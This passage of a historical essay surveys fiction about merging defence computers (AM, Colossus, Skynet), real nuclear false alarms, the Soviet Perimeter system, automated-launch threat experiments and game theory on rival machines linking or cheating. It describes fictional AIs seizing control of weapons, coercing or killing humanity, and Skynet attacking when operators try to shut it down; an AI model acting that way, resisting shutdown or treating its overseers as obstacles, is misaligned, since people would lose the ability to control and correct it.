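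### AM

Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" appeared in the magazine *If* in March 1967, two months after the American edition of *Colossus*. It is the best-known story of a merger after Jones's, although the merger takes up only a few lines. The Cold War has become a third world war so complicated that the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build an underground computer to run it. All three machines are called AM, which at first stood for Allied Mastercomputer. They grow until they honeycomb the planet. One day AM becomes conscious, joins its parts into one machine and uses its war data to kill everybody except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

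When the story opens, AM has been torturing its captives for 109 years. It hates people because they gave it a mind but left it shut up in rock, unable to wander or create and skilled only at killing. In the end two of the captives, Ted and Ellen, kill the others out of mercy, and Ted kills Ellen. AM turns Ted into a soft, mouthless creature that cannot harm itself.

Ellison's machine, AM, offers humans no bargain. Colossus keeps the purpose its makers gave it, preventing war, but pursues it in a way they did not want. AM was built to fight a war, and once it has defeated all its makers at once, it has nothing left to do but take revenge.

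Given the dates, it is unlikely that either Jones or Ellison borrowed from the other. Jones could have read Smith's story, but there is no sign that he did. Someone who thought long enough about two rival defence computers might well have come up with a merger independently, and the stories are different enough to make it plausible that Jones did.

| Story | Who built the machines | How they made contact | What they wanted | What became of people |
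|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, 1950 | The United States and an unnamed rival | By an unexplained signal, then by physical coupling in the Arctic | An end to machines built for killing, and room to multiply | Helpless for a time, then partners |
| Asimov, 1950 | A world at peace, one Machine for each Region | Each used the others' results as data | The good of humanity, and their own survival as a means to it | Prosperous, without control of their future |
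| Dick, 1953 | Both superpowers | Not explained | To keep people from fighting until they no longer wished to | Deceived underground; a few begin to live together |
| Bova, 1962 | The United States alone | No second machine | Nothing | Unharmed, apart from the officers who used it |
| *Star Trek*, 1967 | Two planets at war | Under a treaty between governments | Nothing | Killed on schedule until Kirk destroys the computers |
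| Ellison, 1967 | The United States, the Soviet Union and China | AM linked itself on becoming conscious | Revenge | Dead, except for five prisoners |

Three of the six stories bring the machines of enemies together, and these three end very differently. In *Colossus*, a government announces that it has given a computer sole charge of its nuclear missiles, and the computer threatens to destroy one city after another until people obey. Neither happens in the four earlier stories, so Jones seems to have added both. They are also the parts of his plot closest to the real weapons of the 1960s.

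### How common the idea was

Marcia Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College in New York State, sorted fiction about computers by theme in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962). The survey appeared in the December 1962 issue of the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. She concluded that American magazines of the 1950s were not full of computers taking over, although the stories in this report might give that impression.

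She found that machines turning on their makers had been an early theme. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a country destroys its machinery after a philosopher warns that machines may evolve and enslave people. An automatic chess player strangles its inventor in an Ambrose Bierce story of the 1890s, and in a 1926 story by Edmond Hamilton, a metal brain builds giants three hundred feet high. But domination no longer seemed to be a major theme. One possible reason, she wrote, was that she had left out robots and looked only at computers, which usually can't move about. Another was that Asimov's laws had made the obedient robot popular with other writers. Her one modern example of a computer waking up is a machine named Emmy, which types "Who am I?" over and over.

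Most of the stories on her list remind readers that people remain responsible for what computers do. In some, a computer causes trouble by following a careless instruction literally. In Arthur C. Clarke's "The Pacifist" (1957), a designer gives a military computer a circuit that lets it solve problems in pure mathematics but makes it answer every military question with an insult. In George R. Price's gloomier "The Maker of Computing Machines", from the same year, the machines can set goals, change them and pursue them indirectly. Their maker realises too late that he should have made them benevolent, and he expects them to destroy themselves with the weapons they have invented.

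Ascher thought the public was still worried. She quoted a 1961 editorial from her local newspaper, which reassured readers who feared a takeover that "one can always pull out the plug". Jones built his plot around a computer that could not be unplugged.

Her survey is useful evidence because she made it before *Colossus* existed and had no reason to look for stories like it. But she does not count stories by theme, and she says her reading was incomplete. Her bibliography contains 28 works of fiction, 25 of them from 1947 or later. Six of those 25 had appeared in *Computers and Automation* itself, whose readers worked with computers and probably didn't want to see them as monsters. The bibliography includes none of the four earlier stories in the table, although she knew the work of Asimov and Dick, since she lists two other stories by Asimov and one other by Dick. She may have left out "The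 Defenders" because its machines are robots, but "The Evitable Conflict" is about computers that run the world and would have fitted her first theme well.

These gaps weaken her conclusion but don't overturn it. Four stories in twelve years, only two of which have rival machines that join up, are too few to be a fashion when the magazines were printing hundreds of stories a year, so Jones was probably not following one in 1966. Anyone who read widely in science fiction could have found the idea, but it was one of many things that writers did with computers and was easy to miss. The films *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail-Safe*, which made accidents in the control of nuclear weapons a popular subject, came out in 1964, after her survey and before his novel.

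In her closing pages Ascher turns from fiction to a worry of her own. She disputes the common claim that a computer only gathers and analyses information while a human being makes the decision. Once somebody has written the program, chosen the questions and settled which facts count, she argues, the decision is "merely a last obvious step". This applies directly to a human in the loop, such as the SAGE officer who approved an attack on a track that the computer had assembled. An operator who sees only what the program selected may give his approval freely and still have very little to decide. Her argument does not depend on the machine being conscious, and it has aged better than most of the plots she surveyed.

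### Soviet attacks on thinking machines

In the spring of 1950, while the stories by Smith and Asimov were on American news-stands, the Soviet press began to mock the idea of a thinking machine. That January, *Time* magazine had put the US Navy's new Mark III computer on its cover, drawn in an officer's cap, and asked whether man could build a superman. Boris Agapov, science editor of the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, replied on 4 May. He ridiculed the excitement as a capitalist daydream in which obedient machines replace workers who might strike and soldiers who might refuse to fight. He also attacked Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

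Harsher articles followed. One in 1952 described cybernetics as a science of obscurantists, and the 1954 edition of an official philosophical dictionary defined it as a reactionary pseudoscience. In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), the historian Slava Gerovitch shows that the critics were mostly journalists and philosophers looking for an American target. Few of them knew much about computers. The campaign did not stop the Soviet state from building its own computers. Sergei Lebedev had the first one running in Kiev by the end of 1950, and weapons designers were eager for more. The official position approved of computers as calculators but rejected claims that they could think.

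After Stalin's death the objection faded quickly. In 1955 the country's leading philosophical journal published a defence of cybernetics by three mathematicians, including Anatoly Kitov, who had read Wiener's book in a restricted military library. A Russian translation of the book appeared in 1958, and the Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics in 1959. By 1961 the Communist Party had promised in its new programme to use cybernetics throughout the economy to help build communism.

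The Soviet physicist Anatoly Mitskevich began publishing science fiction about intelligent machines in 1958, under the pen name Anatoly Dneprov. In his story "Crabs on the Island", a Western weapons engineer called Cookling puts a small metal crab on an uninhabited island with heaps of metal. The crab builds copies of itself, with slight variations, and when the metal runs out the copies start to eat each other. Cookling hopes the survivors will be ideal weapons for devouring an enemy's tanks and guns. Instead the crabs get bigger and clumsier, and one kills him for the metal in his teeth.

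Dneprov also set a story about a dangerous machine in the Soviet Union. In "Suema", from the same year, a self-improving laboratory computer reads everything it can get, becomes curious about its inventor and tries to cut him open to see how he works. The inventor escapes and decides that the next version needs better restraints. In "The Game" (1961), hundreds of mathematicians in a stadium follow simple rules for passing numbers to one another. Afterwards they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows. Dneprov meant this to show that a machine could translate without understanding. The American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument, the Chinese room, nineteen years later.

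Other Soviet writers treated runaway machines as a nuisance. In Arkady and Boris Strugatsky's "Spontaneous Reflex" (1958), a robot designed for work on other planets gets bored and goes for a walk, frightening everyone it meets until the engineers manage to switch it off. In 1964 Yevgeny Veltistov introduced Elektronik, a robot schoolboy who runs away from the professor who made him. The character became a favourite with Soviet children, and Anton Pervushin alludes to him in the title of "Boys from a Suitcase", a chapter on Soviet science fiction in the collection *Imagining AI* (2023). The chapter's subtitle names two figures, the evil robot, which describes Cookling's crabs, and the funny robot, which describes Elektronik.

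In no known Soviet story do an American and a Soviet computer join forces. One may exist, because Soviet magazines printed a lot of science fiction that nobody has translated. The nearest thing from the Eastern bloc is probably *Golem XIV* by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, the first part of which appeared in 1973. In it, the Pentagon spends a fortune on ever more intelligent strategic computers, and the best of them lose interest in war and prefer philosophy. But these computers are all American, and the story has no Soviet counterpart to them.

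Politics probably explains much of the gap. In a merger story, the two governments are equally foolish, the two machines are equally dangerous, and both countries end up in the same position. Jones could publish that in London, but a writer in Moscow would have had to tell the censors that a Soviet defence computer might turn on the Soviet state and that neither system was much better than the other. Military secrecy made such a story even harder to write, since no Soviet newspaper would have described a Soviet equivalent of SAGE.

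## Handing the weapons to a machine

The President in *Colossus* gives his missiles to a computer because he expects people to do the job badly. Real governments shared that worry and feared two opposite failures. If officers have to check a warning, wake the leader and wait for an answer, enemy missiles may land before any order goes out and kill everyone who could give one. A system fast enough to respond before they land can also act on a false alarm. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" problem, because nuclear weapons must always fire when the leader orders it and never otherwise. Most changes that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet.

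Governments could let their own officers decide when to launch. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders this authority for certain circumstances. An enemy who destroyed Washington would then still face retaliation, but an officer might also start a war on his own.

Launch on warning keeps the decision with the president but makes it depend on sensors. American satellites in service from around 1970 could detect the flame of a rising missile and gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack from Soviet territory. For missiles from submarines off the coast, the warning time was three to seven minutes. These figures come from *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. By the late 1970s, American war plans included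 an option to launch while under attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of such plans, thought this weakened the older safeguard of having commanders wait for proof that an attack was real.

A government can also hand the decision to a machine. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that the more countries fear losing their second strike, the riskier the automation they will accept. They suggest automation might also attract a ruler who fears a coup and wants as few people as possible between himself and the weapons. They don't think automation is always dangerous, since a good system could speed up the checking and leave leaders more time to think. But a machine that follows fixed rules performs badly in situations its programmers did not foresee, and no programmer has experience of a nuclear attack by one superpower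 on another.

### The doomsday machine and the steering wheel

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a physicist who worked on strategy at the RAND Corporation, described a hypothetical, extreme form of automatic retaliation. For about $10 billion, the United States could build a device able to kill everyone on earth, bury it thousands of feet down and connect it to a computer that monitored hundreds of sensors around the country. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, it would set off the device. In a variant, one country would list acts forbidden to the other, and the computer would destroy the world if it detected any of them.

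Kahn did not want anyone to build this machine. It had most of the qualities he listed for a good deterrent. It was frightening, hard to evade, easy to understand and fairly cheap. But nobody could control it, and if deterrence failed even once, through an accident or an enemy's misjudgement, everyone would die. Kahn was criticising the common view that safety lay in making nuclear war as terrible and as certain as possible. People who held that view should have welcomed his machine, but hardly any did.

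The economist Thomas Schelling asked why anyone would believe a nuclear threat. A president who fires at a country that can fire back is probably killing his own people, so an opponent may reasonably expect him not to fire. Schelling's answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was the "threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountaineers roped together. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But he can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip, and the other may give way before that happens.

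Suppose an opponent would gain V by crossing a line but lose L if the weapons fired in response, which would happen with probability q. He should stay back if q × L is greater than V. If the loss is, for example, a thousand times the gain, q only has to exceed one in a thousand. A threat can therefore work even when it will probably not be carried out, but a leader in full control of himself and his weapons may have trouble persuading anyone that q is above zero.

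Giving up control makes a threat more credible. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automatic launch system commits a government in a similar way, because a computer won't hold back to save itself unless somebody has programmed it to.

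The argument has two weak points. First, it works only if the other driver sees the wheel thrown away and still has his own. Jones's President meets the first condition by going on television, but he doesn't consider what happens if the other side has also handed its weapons to a machine. Second, the machine may fire when nobody has crossed any line. If the chance of that were 1 per cent a year, again an invented figure, it would add up to about 26 per cent over thirty years, and the country that built the machine would suffer as much as its enemy.

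### Four stories, four faults

Novelists and film-makers wrote four well-known stories about giving up control in this way, and each one blames something different.

In *Fail-Safe* (1962), a novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, a small part burns out in a machine at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and missiles. One group of bombers then receives what looks like a valid order to attack Moscow. After a certain point, the crews must ignore any voice on the radio, even the President's, because an enemy could imitate it, so nobody can correct the mistake. The President helps the Soviet Union try to shoot down the bombers, but Moscow is destroyed, and he has an American crew bomb New York to prove that the attack was an accident. The philosopher Sidney Hook attacked the book for making such accidents seem inevitable. In the real procedure,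 bombers turned back unless they received a coded order to go on, and several people had to handle and verify that order, so a single burnt-out part would most likely have sent them home.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet government has built Kahn's doomsday machine, and it works perfectly. It will go off automatically if a bomb lands, and nobody can switch it off. An American general who has gone mad sends his bombers to the Soviet Union, using a plan that lets a junior commander order retaliation if Washington has been destroyed. Strangelove, the President's scientific adviser, explains that the machine has to be automatic because this "rules out human meddling". Then he asks why the Soviets told no one about it. The premier had planned to announce it at the Party Congress on Monday, so it was still secret and could not deter the attack.

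*WarGames* (1983) begins with a surprise drill in which many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys. An engineer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, persuades the government to replace them with WOPR, a computer that constantly simulates wars. A teenager looking for games breaks into it and starts one called "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer cannot tell the game from reality, and it shows Soviet missiles and submarines on the screens of real commanders. They agree to wait until the first bases on the target list should have been hit, and people at those bases answer the telephone. The computer then tries to launch by itself, and nobody dares to disconnect it because the silos would take a shutdown to mean that the enemy had destroyed it. It stops only after it plays noughts and crosses against itself and learns that some games have no winner.

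In *The Terminator* (1984), the fault lies in the machine's own aims. *The Future of AI Is War* (Klare, 2023) describes Skynet as a supercomputer that was designed to control American nuclear weapons and decides to wipe out humanity as a threat to its existence. Many summaries add that it attacked because its operators tried to shut it down, a detail that comes from the 1991 sequel. In that film, Skynet has no Guardian to help it, so it fires at Russia, knowing that Russian retaliation will kill its enemies at home.

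*Colossus* is closest to *The Terminator*, since better wiring, more openness or a better simulation would not have helped Forbin. His computer detects missiles correctly and knows that the war is real. It can also choose how many people to kill, the one ability that Kahn's device lacked.

### False alarms on record

In these stories, machines cause a crisis only through luck or malice, but real warning systems did so in ordinary use. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) recounts that on 5 October 1960, signals received at NORAD from the new radar at Thule in Greenland indicated with 99.9 per cent certainty that a massive Soviet attack was under way. The radar had detected the moon. It measured distance by timing the echo of each pulse, but a pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, far longer than the designers had allowed for. The equipment therefore matched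 the echoes to later pulses and placed the moon within missile range.

Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of missiles on the way and NORAD at its highest level of alert. The National Security Archive, which published declassified extracts from a top-secret 1975 history of American warning systems by the Institute for Defense Analyses, instead describes a report that staff quickly understood to be false. Neither account gives the length of the false alarm. The usual story credits Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, with asking where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learning that he was in New York.

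By the late 1970s, American officers had a routine for doubtful warnings. Duty officers at the main command centres held a telephone conference, as they did between 1,500 and 2,000 times a year. If the threat seemed real, they called a Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in people as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step was to bring in the president. According to the National Security Archive, officers called a Threat Assessment Conference on 3 October 1979 after a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile.

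Five weeks later, on 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes missile crews under the Great Plains strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, says that leaders stood down after six minutes because satellites had not confirmed any launches.

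According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. The press had heard that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to President Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the Pentagon drafted a reply that called his message inaccurate and unacceptable. But Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

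A famous story about the November 1979 alarm probably describes the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Odom, who was Brzezinski's military assistant, told him that 250 missiles were coming and then that it was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the President when a third call cancelled the warning. Gates blamed the exercise tape, and the Archive's 2012 account follows him in dating the call to November. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before nine in the morning, and Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June. The June alarm began at about 2.25 a.m. in Washington and lasted long enough for three calls, and its screens showed numbers full of twos, like the 2,200 Odom reported.

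Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs that night from declassified documents. A screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. By one account, officers telephoned NORAD and heard that no sensor had detected anything. SAC nevertheless sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines two minutes after the first reading. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later, and the crews switched the engines off. Then SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2.37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

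By 2.40 NORAD had formally judged the information false. Nine minutes later, the duty officer at the Pentagon still escalated the matter to a Threat Assessment Conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2.57, which was 32 minutes after the first false reading at SAC. A Senate report said that the officer had called it to close the incident properly. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, since everybody on the line already thought the data were wrong.

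NORAD returned its computers to the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June they gave another false warning of missiles. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD ruled out an attack within four minutes, but SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum from the same day, reports that this time officers had kept the alarm from escalating to a Threat Assessment Conference.

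Engineers traced the fault to a computer chip worth less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message with the number of incoming missiles, normally 000, to check that its lines were working. The chip put twos in place of some of the zeros. That substitution doesn't explain the six missiles that appeared on a Pentagon screen on 6 June, or the 9,000 that had appeared at another command post on 28 May. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests. He warned that some other fault might cause another alarm, but said that the people reading the screens would prevent any irreversible step.

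Podvig is less confident about those people. They had direct satellite and radar data showing that nothing was happening, but still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists required it. He asks what they would have done with a polished assessment from an AI system that nobody at NORAD could explain. Scott Sagan, who studied the same incidents, adds that they happened in quiet periods, and that officers might have gone further during a crisis or if a real Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm.

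An automatic system that fired whenever SAC's screen showed an attack would have fired on 3 June 1980, while one that also needed satellites and radars to detect the attack would not have. Sensors can also be wrong, as the false alarms involving the moon and the Oregon radar show. Whether such a system fires by mistake therefore depends largely on which signal the designers connect to the weapons. Jones says very little about this because his computer never makes such a mistake.

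The most famous alarm is Soviet and is also the worst documented. On 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported to a bunker south of Moscow that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided within minutes that the alarm was false, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds seems to have fooled the satellite. Schwartz and Horowitz say that Petrov did not report the warning to his superiors, but in other accounts he telephoned them and called it a malfunction. There is no Soviet equivalent of the American files, and the story depends mostly on what Petrov and a retired general said in the 1990s. It is uncertain whether he prevented a war, because his superiors would probably have waited for ground radars to confirm the attack.

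### Perimeter

While Petrov was on duty, Soviet engineers were working on Perimeter, a system that resembled the one in *Dr. Strangelove*. Soviet leaders feared that American missiles would kill them before they could order retaliation. Perimeter, which Westerners often call Dead Hand, was meant to make sure the order still went out. It entered service in about 1985.

Leaders had to switch the system on first, presumably in a crisis. It then monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. These rockets would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

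Writers disagree about how automated Perimeter was. Schwartz and Horowitz cite it as proof that the Soviet Union deployed an automated launch system, but they then describe a semi-autonomous one, in which officers in a bunker take the last step. The journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) is the best-known account, reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The National Security Archive also calls the system semi-automatic, and says that only the Russian authorities could settle how it developed, by releasing their records. The evidence so far favours the view that a person made the final decision, although a junior officer in a bunker under bombardment, with no superior to ask, would have had little reason to refuse. Blair, who brought the system to public attention in 1993, was uneasy that it relied on so few people and so much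 automation.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, defended it, arguing that it made launch on warning less tempting. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow his death could wait to see whether an alarm was real. If Yarynich was right, automatic retaliation can make a false alarm less dangerous. His argument would also explain why the Soviets would keep such a system secret, which puzzles Dr. Strangelove in the film. Although Perimeter could not deter the Americans unless they knew about it, it could still calm Soviet leaders.

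*Dr. Strangelove* came out about twenty years before Perimeter, so it was not based on the Soviet system. Kubrick took the idea of the doomsday machine from Kahn. *Fail-Safe* came out eighteen years before the event it most resembles, the chip failure of June 1980. The moon alarm could have influenced it, since newspapers had reported that alarm by the end of 1960. *WarGames* is the clearest case of a story that may have drawn on real events, because its writers developed the script after newspapers had reported the November 1979 alarm, in which a simulated attack appeared on real screens. It opened almost four months before Petrov's alarm, which nobody outside the Soviet military heard about until after the Cold War. *Colossus* came out after the moon alarm but well before Perimeter and the alarms of 1979 to 1983.

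### Would an automatic threat work?

For decades, nobody directly tested Schelling's argument about the steering wheel, because no government has openly made a nuclear threat that a computer would carry out. Schwartz and Horowitz tested it by giving people in Britain a scenario set in 2030. In it, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns the alliance not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

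Everyone first read a vague version of the warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read one in which Putin promised to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO crossed his line. Some read that he would give the order himself, and others that an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. The AI version added that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In the first experiment, it also said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later two experiments to make the test harder. Because so few Members of Parliament (MPs) took part, each read both nuclear threats, in random order.

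The table shows the effect of the automatic threat compared with the nuclear threat that Putin would carry out himself.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, which could be chance |
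| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher | Slightly higher, which could be chance | 0.18 higher on a seven-point scale |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, which could be chance |

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, 56 per cent of people thought Russia would probably fire after an explicit warning, compared with 35 per cent after the vague one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation then roughly doubled the share who were strongly against crossing it, from 10.9 to 20 per cent.

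Oddly, MPs put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer was in charge, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the computer was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimates for a machine that nobody could bargain with, or that they would find it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Either explanation is possible, but the difference is small and comes from 117 people, so it is only weak evidence that Schelling's argument holds for the people whose opinion would matter most.

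The experiments also leave out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing an opponent that the system is on, because the researchers simply tell participants that it is. An opponent can see a driver throw a steering wheel out of a window, but can't tell from outside whether software would really launch. A government might also keep a hidden override, and its enemies would suspect this. Explicit nuclear threats also worked against Russia by making the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automatic launch to anyone, though Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own version of Dead Hand.

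### What governments now promise

No nuclear power says it wants to hand its weapons to a machine. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements in favour of human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. India made its own commitment in February 2026, and the Trump administration repeated the American one that May.

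The promises differ in how much they cover. The American one applies to "informing and executing" the president's decision, and a joint paper by the United States, Britain and France in 2022 used similar words. "Informing" matters because the information was wrong in 1979 and 1980. The statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision, so a government could keep to it while a machine prepared everything the leader saw. Russia says human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it objects to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition.

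Russia's objection is self-serving but has some basis. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds it unclear what states mean by a human in the loop, or by a human "on the loop", who can stop a machine but does not have to approve its actions. States have not agreed on limits for AI in nuclear operations and are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

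Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They cite Dead Hand as a precedent and expect automatic launch to appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Israel and North Korea, the two nuclear-armed states missing from the list, have small arsenals that an enemy might hope to destroy in a first strike. Under a North Korean law of September 2022, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch it.

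## Why machines built as enemies would cooperate

A government that gives a computer control of its missiles assumes that the computer will stay on its side. Colossus and Guardian don't, although neither has broken down and no enemy has tampered with them. Because each country built its machine to threaten the other, a merger story has to explain motives that a story about a single runaway machine can leave vague.

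### What the orders leave out

Each government tells its machine to prevent war, but does not add that its own country should come out ahead, because the people giving the order take that for granted. Each machine has only the order to follow, so it has the same aim as its rival, while the governments also want peace on terms that suit them.

A link lets each machine check with the other whether a radar echo is really an attack, and find out what the other is about to do. If the owners try to cut the link, or might start a war themselves, they become obstacles to carrying out the order they gave the machines.

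This argument depends heavily on the wording of the order. A real government would more likely order its machine to prevent attacks on its own territory. Colossus could then obey by destroying the Soviet Union in a first strike, and Guardian could obey by destroying the United States. Mutual deterrence rules this out, because enough missiles would survive to strike back. So the two wordings lead to the same policy only while neither side can win by attacking. If the United States had a perfect missile defence, Colossus could protect it without Guardian's cooperation.

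A careful designer could also tell the machine to put American interests first. That would make a merger less likely, but it would give a computer with nuclear missiles a reason to seek an advantage over its rival, as governments were already doing.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of war is 2 per cent a year without the link and 0.1 per cent with it. Over thirty years, the link would cut the total risk from about 45 per cent to about 3 per cent.

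If both governments score their machines only on how well they reduce the chance of war, each machine can score better by linking with the other. Neither gains by sending false information over the link, since a falsehood that made war more likely would lower both scores equally.

But each machine has to be fairly sure that the other shares its aim. Suppose Guardian may be loyal to Moscow, in which case it would use what it learned to plan an attack, raising the yearly chance of war to 10 per cent. If Colossus thinks this has probability r, it expects the yearly risk with the link to be 0.1 × (1 − r) + 10 × r per cent. Colossus should open the link if this is lower than the 2 per cent risk without it, which is true when r is below about 0.19, or roughly one in five.

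If each government scores its machine only on its own advantage over the other side, no link between the machines can benefit both. If a link moves the balance three points towards Washington, the American machine gains three points and the Soviet machine loses three.

Most real governments care about both survival and advantage. Suppose each machine loses five points for every percentage point of yearly war risk and gains one point for every point of advantage. Each can report its forces honestly over the link or hide some of them. If both report honestly, the risk is 0.1 per cent. If only one hides forces, the risk is 1 per cent and that machine gains a six-point advantage. If both hide forces, the link is useless and the risk returns to 2 per cent.

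| | Guardian is honest | Guardian cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus is honest | −0.5 each | Colossus −11, Guardian +1 |
| Colossus cheats | Colossus +1, Guardian −11 | −10 each |

Each machine does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and score −10, although each would have scored −0.5 if neither had cheated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Checking can change the result. Suppose an honest machine that catches a cheat closes the link at once, which leaves the cheat with −10. If the chance of getting caught is d, cheating an honest partner scores 1 − 11 × d on average, which is worse than −0.5 once d is above about 0.14. The machines could therefore cooperate even if they caught only one cheat in six. But this assumes that the other side catches the cheat before it can profit. If the hidden forces were enough to win a war outright, catching the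 cheat later would not help.

Merging is a more drastic solution. Two machines with the same aim could exchange warnings and stay separate, but either might then cheat the other, a risk that merging into one machine removes.

### What each story assumes

Jones assumes that the machines' only goal is to prevent war, which is why Colossus and Guardian agree so quickly. This goal also helps to explain their cruelty. An order to prevent war doesn't limit how many people may die in peacetime, so a machine could judge that restoring the link justified destroying a town. The promise to deal with famine and disease is harder to derive from such an order, unless Colossus regards them as causes of war.

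Asimov's Machines and the robots in "The Defenders" also share an aim with their counterparts, because their makers forbade them to harm people. In Smith's *Dynasty of the Lost*, the common interest comes from both computers' own resentment at being bred for killing. They could have joined forces even if each government had ordered its computer to be patriotic.

Ellison's AM differs from the other computers in these stories. It unites three machines that were built to win a war against one another and had good reason to stay apart. Ellison doesn't explain why all three would share AM's hatred of people.

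The planets in "A Taste of Armageddon" want both to win and to survive, and their governments cooperate, rather than their computers. Each government uses the gruesome daily count of the dead to check that the other side is keeping to the treaty.

### Spies and divided loyalty

Jones's readers already knew of people who, like Colossus, had helped the side they were supposed to work against. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb, confessed in January 1950 to passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. Two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, disappeared in 1951 and later turned up in Moscow. In 1962 a court jailed John Vassall, an Admiralty clerk whom Soviet agents had blackmailed into copying naval documents. Kim Philby, a former senior British intelligence officer, followed Burgess and Maclean to Moscow in 1963.

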